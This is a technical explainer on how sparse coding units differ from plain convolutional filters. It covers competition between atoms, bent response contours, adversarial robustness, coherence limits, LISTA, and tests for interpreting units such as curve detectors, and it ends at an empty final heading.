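Atoms with no overlap don't inhibit each other directly, but one can still affect the other by silencing a third atom that overlaps with both and would otherwise inhibit the other. In a convolutional dictionary, copies of one atom at neighbouring positions count as separate atoms and also compete. Paiton reports an unpublished comparison on video in which overlapping positions gave a lower error with fewer active units than separate patches did.

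A unit's response can therefore depend on parts of the image outside its patch. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) describes a model unit that responds less to a pattern in the centre when more stripes surround it. High-contrast stripes with the same orientation as the centre reduce the response most, as they do for neurons in the macaque visual cortex. The atom's picture doesn't show this effect because it covers only the atom's own pixels.

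### Why competition bends a contour

A contour line on a map joins places of equal height. An iso-response contour does the same for images, joining those that give a unit the same response. For a filter w followed by any function g of its own response, such as ReLU, these contours are straight. Adding a pattern e to the image gives

g(w · (x + e)) = g(w · x + w · e)

which equals g(w · x) whenever w · e = 0. A patch of 256 pixels has 255 independent directions that satisfy this, and one can go as far as one likes in any of them without changing the response. This is how a faint line and a high-contrast dot could give the same response of 6 in the earlier example.

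In the two-atom example, let v be the pattern of length 1, perpendicular to the first atom, for which φ₂ = 0.8φ₁ + 0.6v. Adding v to the input increases its dot product with the second atom without changing its dot product with the first.

| Input | Plain first filter | First LCA unit | Second LCA unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| φ₁ + 0.3v | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| φ₁ + 0.6v | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
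| φ₁ + 0.75v | 0.90 | 0 | 1.15 |

The last input is exactly 1.25 times the second atom. The first plain filter responds to this input as strongly as it does to its own pattern, while the first LCA unit outputs zero.

To work out the contour, write the input as pφ₁ + qv. As long as q is between 0 and 0.033, the second unit is silent and the first coefficient is p − 0.1, as in the filter bank. When both units are active, it is

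a₁ = p − 1.33q − 0.06

Keeping a₁ at 0.9 while q rises to 0.3 requires raising p from 1 to 1.36. The contour therefore bends away from the origin, where the image is blank. Paiton and colleagues call this "exo-origin" curvature. With this penalty, a contour is actually made of straight pieces, with a corner wherever an atom becomes active or inactive. In a large dictionary, the contour has so many corners that it looks curved.

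The contour bends because the threshold removes some atoms from the competition, and which ones it removes depends on the image. Inhibition alone wouldn't bend it. If the threshold were zero and coefficients could be negative, the first coefficient would be p − 1.33q for every input. Its contours would be straight but tilted, and the unit would be a linear filter perpendicular to the second atom, like the inverse filters in ICA.

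In *A geometric approach to sparse coding yields insight into nonlinear responses*, Vilanker, Golden and Field show the same effect with three atoms in two dimensions. At a sparsity penalty of 0.001, the contours were nearly straight and all three atoms were active for almost every input. At 0.25, the contours curved, and at most two atoms were substantially active at once. So a sparse coding model has selective units only if the penalty is large enough.

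### Measuring the bend in trained dictionaries

Paiton and colleagues looked for these bends in LCA networks trained on whitened 16 × 16 patches from photographs of natural scenes. The networks had 512, 1,024 and 2,560 units, which is two, four and ten times the number of pixels in a patch.

The experiment covered 100 randomly chosen units in each network, with 600 planes per unit. A plane is a set of images made by mixing two patterns, one of which was always the unit's own atom. In 300 of each unit's planes, the second pattern was another dictionary atom with its overlap with the unit's atom removed. In the other 300, it was a random pattern perpendicular to the unit's atom. Each plane had 900 inputs, for a total of 54 million per network.

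They then fitted one curve to the contour at half the unit's maximum response in the plane, and another to the response as the input moved sideways from the atom. For a plain filter, both would be straight lines. For the LCA units, the contours bent away from the origin in nearly all the planes that involved another atom, and the response fell as the input moved sideways. The curvature increased with dictionary size. Paiton's thesis suggests that this is because atoms in larger dictionaries lie at smaller angles to their neighbours and so inhibit each other more.

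The method may exaggerate the bending, because the researchers measured the responses on one side of the atom and mirrored them to the other. In planes with a second atom, they measured the side towards that atom, where competition is strongest. In the two-atom example, the contour bends only on that side, so mirroring it would produce a bend on both. The random planes, which have no such preferred side, showed less curvature, as expected, but give a more representative picture of an atom's surroundings.

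### Gratings and three kinds of network

A bent contour should make a unit more selective. To test this, Paiton and colleagues first used gratings, the full-field stripes neuroscientists use to study the visual cortex. They trained three networks of 768 units on one million natural patches. The networks were a linear autoencoder related to ICA, a sparse autoencoder whose units apply a sigmoid to their own responses, and LCA. All three learned Gabor-like filters.

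Each unit received gratings at the frequency its weights favoured, in 16 orientations and 8 phases. The score was the circular variance, which is 0 if a unit responds to only one orientation and 1 if it responds equally to all. At every spatial frequency, LCA units generally scored lower, so they were more selective for orientation. Adding units to the LCA network affected the scores much less than the choice of network type did.

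This comparison is weakened, as in the chart experiment, because each network learned its own weights. A long, narrow linear filter can also be sharply tuned to gratings, since it adds up many pixels along a stripe. And we can't tell from gratings whether a unit confuses its preferred pattern with a different one of higher contrast. Paiton and colleagues make the last two points themselves, and they followed up with a better experiment.

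### The same weights with and without competition

For the follow-up, they copied the weights of each LCA network into a linear network, so that every atom had a filter with identical weights. Any difference between their responses then had to come from the computation.

The researchers showed both networks the same natural patches, which neither had seen in training. The article says there were 100,000 patches, but its appendix says 10,000. For each unit, the researchers found the strongest response to any patch and selected all patches that produced at least half that response. A very selective unit would have few selected patches.

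LCA units had fewer than their linear counterparts in all three networks. The number fell slightly for LCA units as the dictionary grew but stayed about the same for linear units. This fits the idea that competition causes the difference, since a larger dictionary gives each LCA unit more units to compete with but doesn't affect a linear filter.

A low count alone doesn't show that a unit responds to the right things, because one unusual patch could produce a response so large that few others reach half of it. The researchers therefore also measured the angle between each selected patch and the unit's weights, with 0° for a perfect match. Because many atoms occupy only part of the patch, the researchers first blanked out the pixels where the atom was weak. The patches selected by LCA units matched the atom more closely than those selected by linear units.

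Contrast explains much of the linear units' behaviour, since a high-contrast patch can drive a unit to half its maximum response even when it matches the unit's filter poorly. In LCA, such a patch also activates atoms that match it better, and these inhibit the unit.

The linear units lacked both a threshold and competition, so the experiment tests the two together. The threshold alone probably had little effect. If a filter's strongest response is 10, subtracting a threshold of 0.8 raises the raw response needed to reach half the maximum from 5 to 5.4. The threshold in these networks was at most 0.8, and the strongest responses were probably above 10, since training patches had a vector length of about 32 and a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the filter would be enough. A third network with the same weights and threshold but no inhibition would have separated the two effects.

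Compared with the chart experiment, this is much stronger evidence that competition itself makes units selective, because it rules out hidden differences in the weights and covers whole networks instead of a few pairs chosen by eye. Competition may not account for all of the contrast on charts, where the images were different and the autoencoder had learned its own filters. The linear units here also weren't trained as filters, so a network trained without competition could learn weights that suit a single pass better than these borrowed ones.

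### Harder to fool

Paiton and colleagues also derive a prediction about adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes that fool a network. An attack designed to raise one unit's response follows the direction in which the response rises fastest, which is perpendicular to the contours. For a plain filter, this is the direction of its weights wherever the attack starts, so the attack only adds a faint copy of the filter to the image. Around an LCA unit, the contours bend, so the attack moves towards the atom first and then along it. The image has to become more like the atom, so a person should be more likely to notice the change.

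The researchers tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Half of the networks used an LCA dictionary learned without labels as their first layer, and the other half used a plain layer trained on the labels with the rest of the network. Each pair had the same number of weights, and the researchers adjusted the networks' confidence so that 90% confidence meant about the same for both. The attack changed an image step by step until the network was 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong label.

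In all but one comparison between two-layer networks, the attack had to change the image more when the first layer was LCA. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. On the digits, the changes often made the image look like the wrong label, and in one example a 1 came to look like a 3. On CIFAR-10, nobody could tell what the changes represented.

The robustness didn't reduce accuracy on the digits, where the LCA networks were slightly more accurate in every pair, at 98.5% to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10 they were less accurate in every pair, by 1 to 5 percentage points. The article's claim that the method doesn't significantly affect accuracy is therefore more convincing for digits than for photographs.

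This experiment doesn't isolate competition as the earlier one did, because only one of the two first layers learned from labels. The paper lists other limits. Its geometric argument predicts the direction of an attack but not its size. The experiment measured how far an attack must go to reach high confidence, not the distance to the nearest misclassified image. Larger dictionaries gave no clear gain in robustness, though their contours should bend more. A second type of attack gave much the same result on digits, but the tests didn't cover every known attack. The paper also points out that ordinary networks with several layers can have bent contours, although nothing in the usual training ensures it.

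### Why the code can still be unstable

*Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Seung, 2022) reports a seemingly opposite result. It measures how much the coefficients of a 784-atom sparse coding dictionary, trained on MNIST, change when the image changes slightly. The score is the length of the change in the coefficients divided by the length of the change in the image, so it would always be 1 if the pixel values themselves were the coefficients.

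The study compared three ways of changing an image: adding random noise, moving it slightly towards a different image, and warping it by displacing points on a coarse grid by about a quarter of a pixel. The sparse codes were most sensitive to warping and least sensitive to noise. This is the wrong order for recognising digits, because a slightly warped 7 is still a 7, while moving towards another image usually means moving towards another digit. The hidden layer of a small network trained on the labels was less sensitive to warping than to moves towards another image. The sparse codes had the wrong order at all five penalty strengths that Seung tried.

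The cause is overlap between atoms that are active together. Take two active atoms with overlap c and change the image by a small amount ε of their difference, φ₁ − φ₂. The first coefficient rises by ε and the second falls by ε, so the code changes by ε√2. The image changes by only ε√(2 − 2c), because most of the two atoms cancels out. The ratio is

1 / √(1 − c)

With c = 0.8, the ratio is 2.24. A plain filter bank with the same two atoms has a ratio of only 0.45 in this direction, so competition makes the code five times as sensitive. On digits, the difference between two overlapping atoms tends to look like a stroke shifted slightly sideways, which is the kind of change warping produces.

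Larger groups of atoms can cancel more completely. Seung examined the code for one digit, which had 122 active atoms. The largest overlap between any two was about 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.6. But some combination of all 122 cancelled so well that the ratio reached 6.33. Two atoms would need an overlap of 0.975 to reach that ratio.

In the table for the two-atom example, the first coefficient falls from 0.90 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 1.15 as v increases. Each unit is more selective than its plain filter because its response changes quickly as the input departs from its atom. These quick changes also make the code sensitive, since the code consists of the units' responses. Paiton and colleagues measured how closely a patch must match its atom before one unit responds strongly, and Seung measured how far all the coefficients move when the patch changes.

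Robustness to attacks is also compatible with this instability. Seung notes that attacks on ordinary networks resemble noise, to which sparse codes are fairly insensitive, and that Paiton and colleagues tested the classifier's decision, not the code. A classifier can be insensitive to much of the instability. If it gives both atoms in the example the same weight, it responds only to the sum of their coefficients, which changes by 0.33 per unit of v, while the coefficients change by −1.33 and 1.67.

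But a classifier has to learn to do this. Seung also classified each digit by its nearest neighbour, the labelled example with the most similar code, and sparse codes did worse than raw pixels for every number of labels. With many labelled examples, a linear classifier did better on sparse codes than on pixels, but no better than on the outputs of a large network with random weights. With few labelled examples, it did worse on sparse codes than on pixels.

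These results come from handwritten digits and a dictionary with only as many atoms as pixels, so the effect's size on photographs is uncertain. Overcomplete dictionaries have more closely overlapping atoms, which could make the effect larger. The type of threshold also matters. Paiton's thesis describes a variant of LCA that doesn't subtract λ from active units. When researchers disturbed its settled code with random noise, it settled on a different code for the same image every time.

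Little or no activation in an atom's map is therefore weak evidence that its pattern is absent. The input φ₁ + 0.6v matches the first atom at 0.86, but that atom's coefficient is only 0.14 because the second atom matches slightly better. A line that shifts by a fraction of a pixel can fade from one atom's map and appear in another's, although a person would see the same line in both images.

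## When do a filter and an atom compute the same thing?

A thresholded filter gives exactly the coefficient of the atom with the same weights if no atoms in the dictionary overlap. If the atoms overlap slightly and only a few are active, thresholded filters still pick out the right atoms but get their coefficients wrong. Dictionaries for photographs seldom meet either condition. Even so, classifiers have recognised objects about as well from plain filter responses as from sparse codes.

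### Atoms that don't overlap

Suppose all atoms have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which makes them orthonormal. The sparse coding formula then splits into one term per atom:

½‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σ |aₖ| = Σ [½(aₖ − φₖ · x)² + λ|aₖ|] + a constant

Each coefficient appears in only one bracket, so it can be chosen without regard to the others. If coefficients can't be negative, the best choice is

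aₖ = ReLU(φₖ · x − λ)

This is a filter with the atom's weights and a bias of −λ. Bowren (2021), in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, reports finding this result after accidentally assuming that the atoms were orthogonal. In LCA, the same assumption sets every inhibition term to zero.

A patch of 256 pixels can have at most 256 mutually perpendicular atoms, so an overcomplete dictionary can't be orthonormal. For a convolutional dictionary to be orthonormal, each atom would also have to be perpendicular to its own shifted copies. Bowren sees no reason in the sparse coding model to expect such atoms. The sign of the bias also matters, because a positive bias would correspond to a negative λ, which rewards large coefficients instead of penalising them.

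### Small overlaps and few active atoms

The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between any two of its atoms. Suppose an image is the sum of k atoms with coefficients between a_min and a_max. The dot product of an active atom with the image is its own coefficient plus k − 1 disturbances from the other active atoms, each no larger than μ × a_max. For a silent atom, there are k disturbances and nothing else. So the dot products are

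active atom: at least a_min − (k − 1) μ a_max

silent atom: at most k μ a_max

A threshold can separate the two groups if the first number is larger than the second, which means

k < ½ (1 + a_min / (μ a_max))

Papyan and colleagues prove this condition for convolutional dictionaries, with an extra allowance for noise. For example, if μ is 0.1 and all nonzero coefficients are 1, k can be as large as 5. Active atoms then have dot products of at least 0.6 and inactive ones at most 0.5, so a threshold of 0.55 finds the right atoms. But the outputs for those atoms can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.85, instead of the true value of 1.

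If the largest coefficient is four times the smallest, the limit drops to a single atom. But full sparse coding is guaranteed to find the right coefficients in the noiseless case whenever k is below ½(1 + 1/μ), however unequal the coefficients are. Here that still allows five atoms.

A fixed bias also fails when contrast varies, as it did for the line filter. In the earlier example, two atoms have an overlap of 0.8. When the input is a copy of the first atom, the dot products are 1 and 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 would silence the second unit. At twice the contrast, the dot products are 2 and 1.6, so both units would respond.

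### Photographs break the condition

In a convolutional dictionary, k is the number of active atoms that touch a given patch, including those centred elsewhere. In the chart experiment, with 16 × 16 atoms at a stride of 4, atoms at 49 positions can touch a patch, giving 6,272 coefficients. If 4% of them are active, k is about 250, and the guarantee requires μ below 0.002. But a straight line that runs the length of its atom has an overlap of 0.75 with a copy shifted 4 pixels along the line. At that coherence, the guarantee covers only one active atom.

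*Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images* (Simon and Elad, 2019) argues that this conflict is hard to avoid. Photographs are largely smooth, so a sparse description needs smooth atoms, and smooth atoms overlap strongly with their shifted copies. Simon and Elad note that convolutional sparse coding has worked well mainly where researchers first removed the smooth part of the image, which leaves Gabor-like atoms. On noisy photographs, convolutional sparse coding was much worse at removing noise than older methods that code each patch separately.

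The overlaps also affect the codes. *Variations on the CSC model* (2018) reports that the code of a natural image relies mostly on shifted copies of the simplest atoms, and that the code is unstable when the crop shifts by a few pixels.

These guarantees are for the worst case, in which all the disturbances add up. In practice, some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel and thresholding can succeed well beyond the limit. Pictures of the atoms don't show how far a dictionary is from the limit. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (2016) compares dictionaries trained on natural images. These dictionaries cover position, orientation and frequency in similar ways but have very different coherence.

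### From one step to many

When one threshold isn't enough, the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) can find the sparse code in repeated steps. For coefficients that can't be negative, each step is

new a = ReLU(a + Φᵀ(x − Φa)/L − λ/L)

The computer rebuilds the image from the current coefficients, subtracts the result from x, and takes the dot product of each atom with what is left. It divides these dot products by L, adds them to the coefficients, and applies the threshold. L is the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, the matrix of dot products between atoms. Dividing by L keeps the steps small enough to converge.

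The coefficients all start at zero, so the first step is ReLU(Φᵀx/L − λ/L). This is an ordinary convolutional layer whose filters are the atoms, scaled by 1/L. If the atoms are orthonormal, L is 1 and the first step gives the final coefficients, as Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*.

For the two atoms with an overlap of 0.8, L is 1.8. With λ = 0.1 and a copy of the first atom as input, the first step gives (0.50, 0.39), which is the output of the plain filter bank, (0.9, 0.7), divided by 1.8. The second coefficient doesn't reach zero until the nineteenth step. The difference between a filter and an atom with the same weights therefore comes from the steps after the first.

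### Learning the steps

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, reduced the number of steps by training them. Their learned ISTA, or LISTA, writes out a fixed number of ISTA steps as the layers of a network. Without negative coefficients, each layer computes

new a = ReLU(W₁x + W₂a − θ)

ISTA is the special case where W₁ is Φᵀ/L, W₂ is the identity matrix minus ΦᵀΦ/L, and θ is λ/L. In LISTA, training sets all three, usually from examples of inputs and their sparse codes. A related version, based on an algorithm that updates one coefficient at a time, reached the same error as that algorithm with a tenth of the computation.

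The units can still suppress each other through W₂. *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2008) describes an earlier encoder meant to predict the code in a single pass. LeCun's group at NYU writes that an encoder this simple generally doesn't predict sparse codes.

After training, the filters in W₁ need not look like the atoms. Ablin and colleagues describe one variant that chooses each filter to output 1 for its own atom and overlap as little as possible with the other atoms. For the two atoms above, the first filter becomes φ₁ − 1.33v, with v as before. Inhibition without a threshold would give the same linear filter. Given a copy of the first atom and a threshold of 0.1, the two new filters output the correct sparse code, (0.9, 0), in one step.

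But the improved filters don't match the sparse code for every input. For the input φ₁ − 0.3v, the first improved filter gives 1.3, while the sparse code stays at 0.9. No single linear filter can match the sparse code in both cases, because the contours of a sparse coding unit bend.

Ablin and colleagues also consider LISTA networks in which W₂ is tied to W₁ and the dictionary. They prove that if such a network converges to the exact sparse code as layers are added, the filters in its last layers must be the atoms, apart from scale. The filters in a network with only a few layers don't have to match the atoms. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021) warns that learned networks of this kind no longer explicitly solve the sparse coding problem, and that their weights may be harder to interpret than ISTA's.

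*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) still presents LISTA as a way to recover a sparse signal from noisy measurements, and cites conditions the weights must satisfy for the network to work on every sparse signal. Simon and Elad built a denoising network from similar layers. They spaced the atoms several pixels apart to reduce overlap, coded the image once for each possible starting position, and averaged the results. The network matched the best supervised methods of the time with far fewer parameters.

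### Is a convolutional network a stack of sparse coders?

Papyan and colleagues apply the single thresholding step to whole networks. They assume that an image x is a sum of a few atoms, and that its list of coefficients is in turn a sum of a few atoms from a second dictionary, and so on. If c₁ and c₂ are the full lists of coefficients, then

x = Φ₁c₁ and c₁ = Φ₂c₂

One can estimate the lists by thresholding twice, first computing ReLU(Φ₁ᵀx + b₁) and then applying the same formula to the result with Φ₂ and b₂. A two-layer convolutional network does exactly this. Each column of Φ₁Φ₂ is a larger pattern made of first-layer atoms, which Papyan and colleagues call a "molecule". According to *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* (2017), two layers of filters of length 3 give molecules of length 5.

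If every list is sparse enough to meet the coherence condition, the network is guaranteed to find the right atoms in every layer. The coefficients it computes are only approximate, and the bound on their error grows from layer to layer. Papyan and colleagues therefore propose solving the full sparse coding problem in each layer, for example with ISTA.

The tests of the theory used artificial one-dimensional signals. Each dictionary consisted of shifted copies of one atom, spaced so that they hardly overlapped. The first layer's coherence was 0.000244, which would allow about 2,000 active atoms of equal strength per patch, but the signals had only eight. Thresholding found the right atoms in all three layers. In a five-layer test with more unequal coefficients, thresholding failed but full sparse coding succeeded. These results confirm the mathematics, but the dictionaries were far easier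 than any for photographs.

These tests didn't include a trained network, and there are reasons to doubt that one would meet the assumptions. First-layer filters in image classifiers include many edges and smooth patches of colour, whose shifted copies overlap strongly unless the stride is large. Biases can be positive after training, which Bowren points out would break the sparse coding interpretation. A classifier is also trained only to give the right label, so its second layer need not retain enough information to rebuild the first layer's output. The equations show that a network's forward pass would be a reasonable way to estimate sparse codes if its filters were suitable atoms, but not that training produces such filters.

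### Recognising objects with and without sparse inference

In *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011) asked whether the extra computation needed to find a sparse code helps a classifier. They learned a convolutional dictionary from whitened greyscale CIFAR-10 images. One system convolved each image with the dictionary's weights, and the other used the same weights to search for a sparse code. Both then separated positive from negative responses, averaged them over small areas (pooling), and passed the result to a standard classifier.

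The table shows the accuracy of convolution and of the best sparse code for each type of noise. The last column gives the share of that code's coefficients that were nonzero.

| Noise added to the images | Convolution | Best sparse code | Non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak random noise | 69.4% | 68.7% | 83% |
| Strong random noise | 60.3% | 63.5% | 69% |
| One random line | 48.5% | 47.0% | 51% |
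| One to three random lines | 35.2% | 33.5% | 49% |

Sparse inference helped only with strong random noise. When the noise consisted of lines, the sparse code represented the lines at the expense of the object. On Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs in 101 categories, convolution again did at least as well as sparse inference. The best system overall used convolution and reached 75.2% on CIFAR-10.

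The best "sparse" codes in the table were not very sparse, however. In the chart experiment, fewer than 4% of the coefficients were active. The sparsest code in the test with very weak noise had 11% active and an accuracy of only 54.4%. Strong sparsity therefore hurt this classifier, and mild sparsity made little difference. Sparsity did help during learning, since filters learned with a sparsity penalty worked better than random ones even when the system used them for plain convolution.

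Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had found something similar in 2008. Their fast encoder only approximated the sparse codes, but recognition was more accurate with it than with exact sparse coding.

### When thresholding helped

Other researchers had found that sparse codes improve recognition. To explain the disagreement, Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014), in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, repeated part of that work with the original code. With 900 filters on overlapping grey patches, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 improved accuracy from 70.1% to 74.7%. Without overlap, the same change lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 40.1%. For 25 filters from their own convolutional dictionary, a threshold of 0.25 cut accuracy from 61.6% to 15.9%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

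They conclude that sparsity helps when the features are redundant, because it removes weak responses that repeat information in stronger ones. The number of filters may matter as much as the overlap between patches, since thresholding didn't help with only 25 filters on overlapping patches. The thresholds are also hard to compare across sets of filters, because a threshold of 0.25 can remove few responses from one set and many from another whose responses are smaller.

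These gains also don't show that competition helps. The 2014 comparison of patches applied a threshold to each response separately, as a bias and ReLU would, so no unit suppressed another. A separate test on finding blood vessels in retinal images did compute sparse codes, but plain convolution worked better.

### Equal accuracy from different units

A classifier uses many responses together, so it can reach the same decision from units that respond to different things. Take the two atoms with an overlap of 0.8 again, with a threshold of 0.1:

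| Input | Plain filters | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first atom | (0.9, 0.7) | (0.9, 0) |
| Copy of the second atom | (0.7, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |

Each plain filter responds strongly to both patterns, while each sparse coding unit responds strongly only to its own. A classifier that picks the larger output is still right every time with either code.

The same holds for any invertible mixture of the responses. Suppose a classifier computes 3a₁ + a₂ from two units. If their sum s = a₁ + a₂ and difference d = a₁ − a₂ replace them, the classifier can compute 2s + d and get the same score for every image, although neither new unit responds like either of the old ones.

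The systems on CIFAR-10 mixed their responses much more than this. Pooling left hardly any zeros even in the sparse codes, and the researchers then usually reduced the pooled responses to 20–70 principal components. Each component combines many units and positions, so the classifier never received the response of a single filter or atom.

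## How can one test whether a unit computes what its picture suggests?

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show what any single unit responds to, so one has to test the unit itself. A label such as "vertical line detector" is a prediction of how the unit will respond to any image the network might receive, and the picture of the weights is only a reason to make that prediction. Five kinds of test can check it, ranging from the weakest, which uses only the filter's weights, to the strongest, which changes the network and records what happens.

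It helps to decide first which claim the label is meant to make, because a unit can pass a test of one claim and fail a test of another. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three claims: that curves themselves cause the unit's response, rather than something that often accompanies them; that the unit responds to curves of all kinds; and that it responds to nothing else.

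### Frequency response of the weights

The easiest test is to take the Fourier transform of each colour channel of the filter. This gives the factor by which the filter multiplies each spatial frequency in each direction. If the factors for horizontal stripes are as large as those for vertical stripes, the label "vertical line" is wrong.

A test should also account for how strong each frequency is in the images. The line filter with rows of (−1, 2, −1) passes the finest stripes about 26 times as strongly as a wave that repeats every 16 pixels. But in photographs whose amplitude falls off as 1/f, the finest stripes start out eight times weaker than that wave, so after filtering they are only about three times as strong as the wave.

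The magnitudes can't distinguish a line from a dot or an edge, as the earlier example showed. The test is exact only for linear filters. It describes an LCA atom's drive before the atoms compete. A unit behind several layers of ReLU has no single frequency response.

### Gratings and drawn stimuli

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus, with everything else held constant. Neuroscientists usually start with gratings and vary their orientation, frequency and phase. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* notes that first-layer units in trained networks often respond most strongly to particular orientations and spatial frequencies, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do.

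Gratings can't separate lines from edges, so the experimenter should next test the unit with lines, edges, dots and corners, first at equal contrast and then at different contrasts. Contrast matters because the line filter responded as strongly to high-contrast dots and edges as to a faint line. The label fails if shapes without the labelled property produce equally strong responses at contrasts common in real images. Tracing iso-response contours extends the test to mixtures of two patterns.

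This test covers only the drawings people think to make, so a unit may respond best to something nobody tried. Simple drawings can also produce responses far outside the range that photographs produce.

### The full range of natural inputs

To find out what excites a unit, one can run the network on many photographs and record the unit's response at every position. One can then divide the range of responses into bins, take the same number of patches from each, and have someone label the patches without knowing the responses. This is better than looking only at the few patches with the strongest responses, as people often do.

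Moderate responses can add more to a unit's average output than strong ones because they are much more common. If a response of 1,000 occurs once in 10,000 patches, it adds 0.1 to the average. A response of 100 that occurs once in 100 patches adds 1. The label is doubtful if much of the average output comes from patches without the property.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A small sample of photographs could easily miss one of the three.

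Photographs can also mislead because some things tend to appear together in them. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of Cammarata and colleagues' curve detectors show clocks. One can find out whether the unit needs the clock by showing it drawn curves without one, but not by showing it more photographs of clocks.

### The weights that build the unit

The weights of a unit in a deeper layer determine which earlier units excite it, which inhibit it, and at what positions. If the earlier units have reliable labels, one can work out what arrangement of features the later unit needs. This is stronger evidence than a set of responses, because the weights apply to every image and not only to those tested. Strong positive weights from units unrelated to the later unit's label would count against that label.

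Interpreting a unit from its weights depends on the labels of earlier units being right. Small weights can also matter when there are many of them. Suppose a unit has ten weights of 1 and 400 weights of 0.05, all from equally active inputs. The small weights together contribute twice as much as the large ones. If half of the small weights were negative, they would roughly cancel out, so one has to check their signs.

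### Removing or editing the unit

The last test is to set a unit's response to zero and record which later units and class scores change. Removing a curve detector should weaken the responses of circle detectors more than those of flat-texture detectors. If it doesn't, the later layers probably don't use the unit as a curve detector, even if curves excite it.

Editing a unit's weights is a stricter test because one can predict the result. Someone who has interpreted the weights correctly should be able to change the unit's preferred orientation by rotating the weights and replacing its inputs with rotated versions. For this reason, Olah and colleagues consider claims about small groups of units falsifiable.

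If removing a unit has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because units with similar preferences may compensate for the loss. In LCA, overlapping atoms do this automatically by encoding the missing atom's part of the image. A large effect is also ambiguous, because later layers may rarely receive a zero from that unit in that context, and some of the damage may come from this unusual input.

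### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers in the Circuits project, which includes *Curve Detectors* and *Zoom In*, applied most of these tests to InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen unexpected units in one of the network's early layers. They respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or smooth content on the other. The photographs that activated them most strongly often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But brushed metal next to a shiny screen also activated them, so they don't need a boundary between two objects.

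For the drawn stimuli, the researchers put a high-frequency pattern on one side of an image and a low-frequency pattern on the other. They rotated the image through 360 degrees and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered all 360 degrees.

The researchers then looked at the weights from the previous layer. For one detector, most of the strong weights fell into two groups. One group of earlier units excited the detector from the left and inhibited it from the right, and the other group did the opposite. To check whether the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights by a few groups of units, each with its own spatial layout. It found the same two groups for all the detectors.

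On images with a single frequency, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. A detector's orientation therefore comes from how its weights to the two groups are arranged in space. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the same layout of weights, rotated from one detector to the next.

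The researchers ranked units in the next layer by how strongly they connected to the fifteen detectors. Eight of the top twenty helped detect boundaries. For example, detectors with the fine detail on the left and detectors with it on the right both excited a unit for vertical boundaries.

This is good but incomplete evidence for the label. The high-frequency group also responded slightly to bright green and magenta, so frequency isn't the only thing that affects its response. To connect non-adjacent layers, the analysis left out the nonlinear steps between them, which by the article's own account is a poor approximation of the network's behaviour. Its account of how later layers use the detectors is based on weights rather than on removing the detectors.

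### Curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues studied ten units in the next layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds most strongly to curves of a different orientation. They drew curves of varying orientation and radius. The drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations. Colour and brightness made little difference.

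A straight edge in the right direction also produced a weak response. This could be because a straight edge is in effect a curve with an infinite radius, or because the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. To find out, the researchers drew angles. A unit responded when one arm of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms came close to the curve. The strongest response rose each time the researchers rounded the corner further.

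The drawings also revealed a weakness, as barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations.

Cammarata labelled more than 800 natural images by hand, taking a fixed number from each bin of response strength, without seeing the unit's responses. Strong responses came almost entirely from curves. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55% of its average output.

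That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata didn't label as curves. The researchers attribute these to noise and to curves too subtle for a tired person to notice. As evidence, they synthesised pictures of the features that contributed to the unit's response to each image, and many contained curves. This argument is partly circular because much of the unit's input comes from earlier curve detectors, so a picture made from their contributions would tend to contain curves even if something else had caused a weak response. Having several people label the same images could have shown how much of the 45% was labelling error.

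The weights give stronger support. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, in which the positive weights trace a curve. The later unit thus detects small pieces of curve at each point along a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same points. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand according to this account. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, over a range of radii and orientations.

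*Curve Detectors* also shows how a reasonable label can be wrong. A unit one layer later looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responded at two other orientations. Photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### How the two labels have fared

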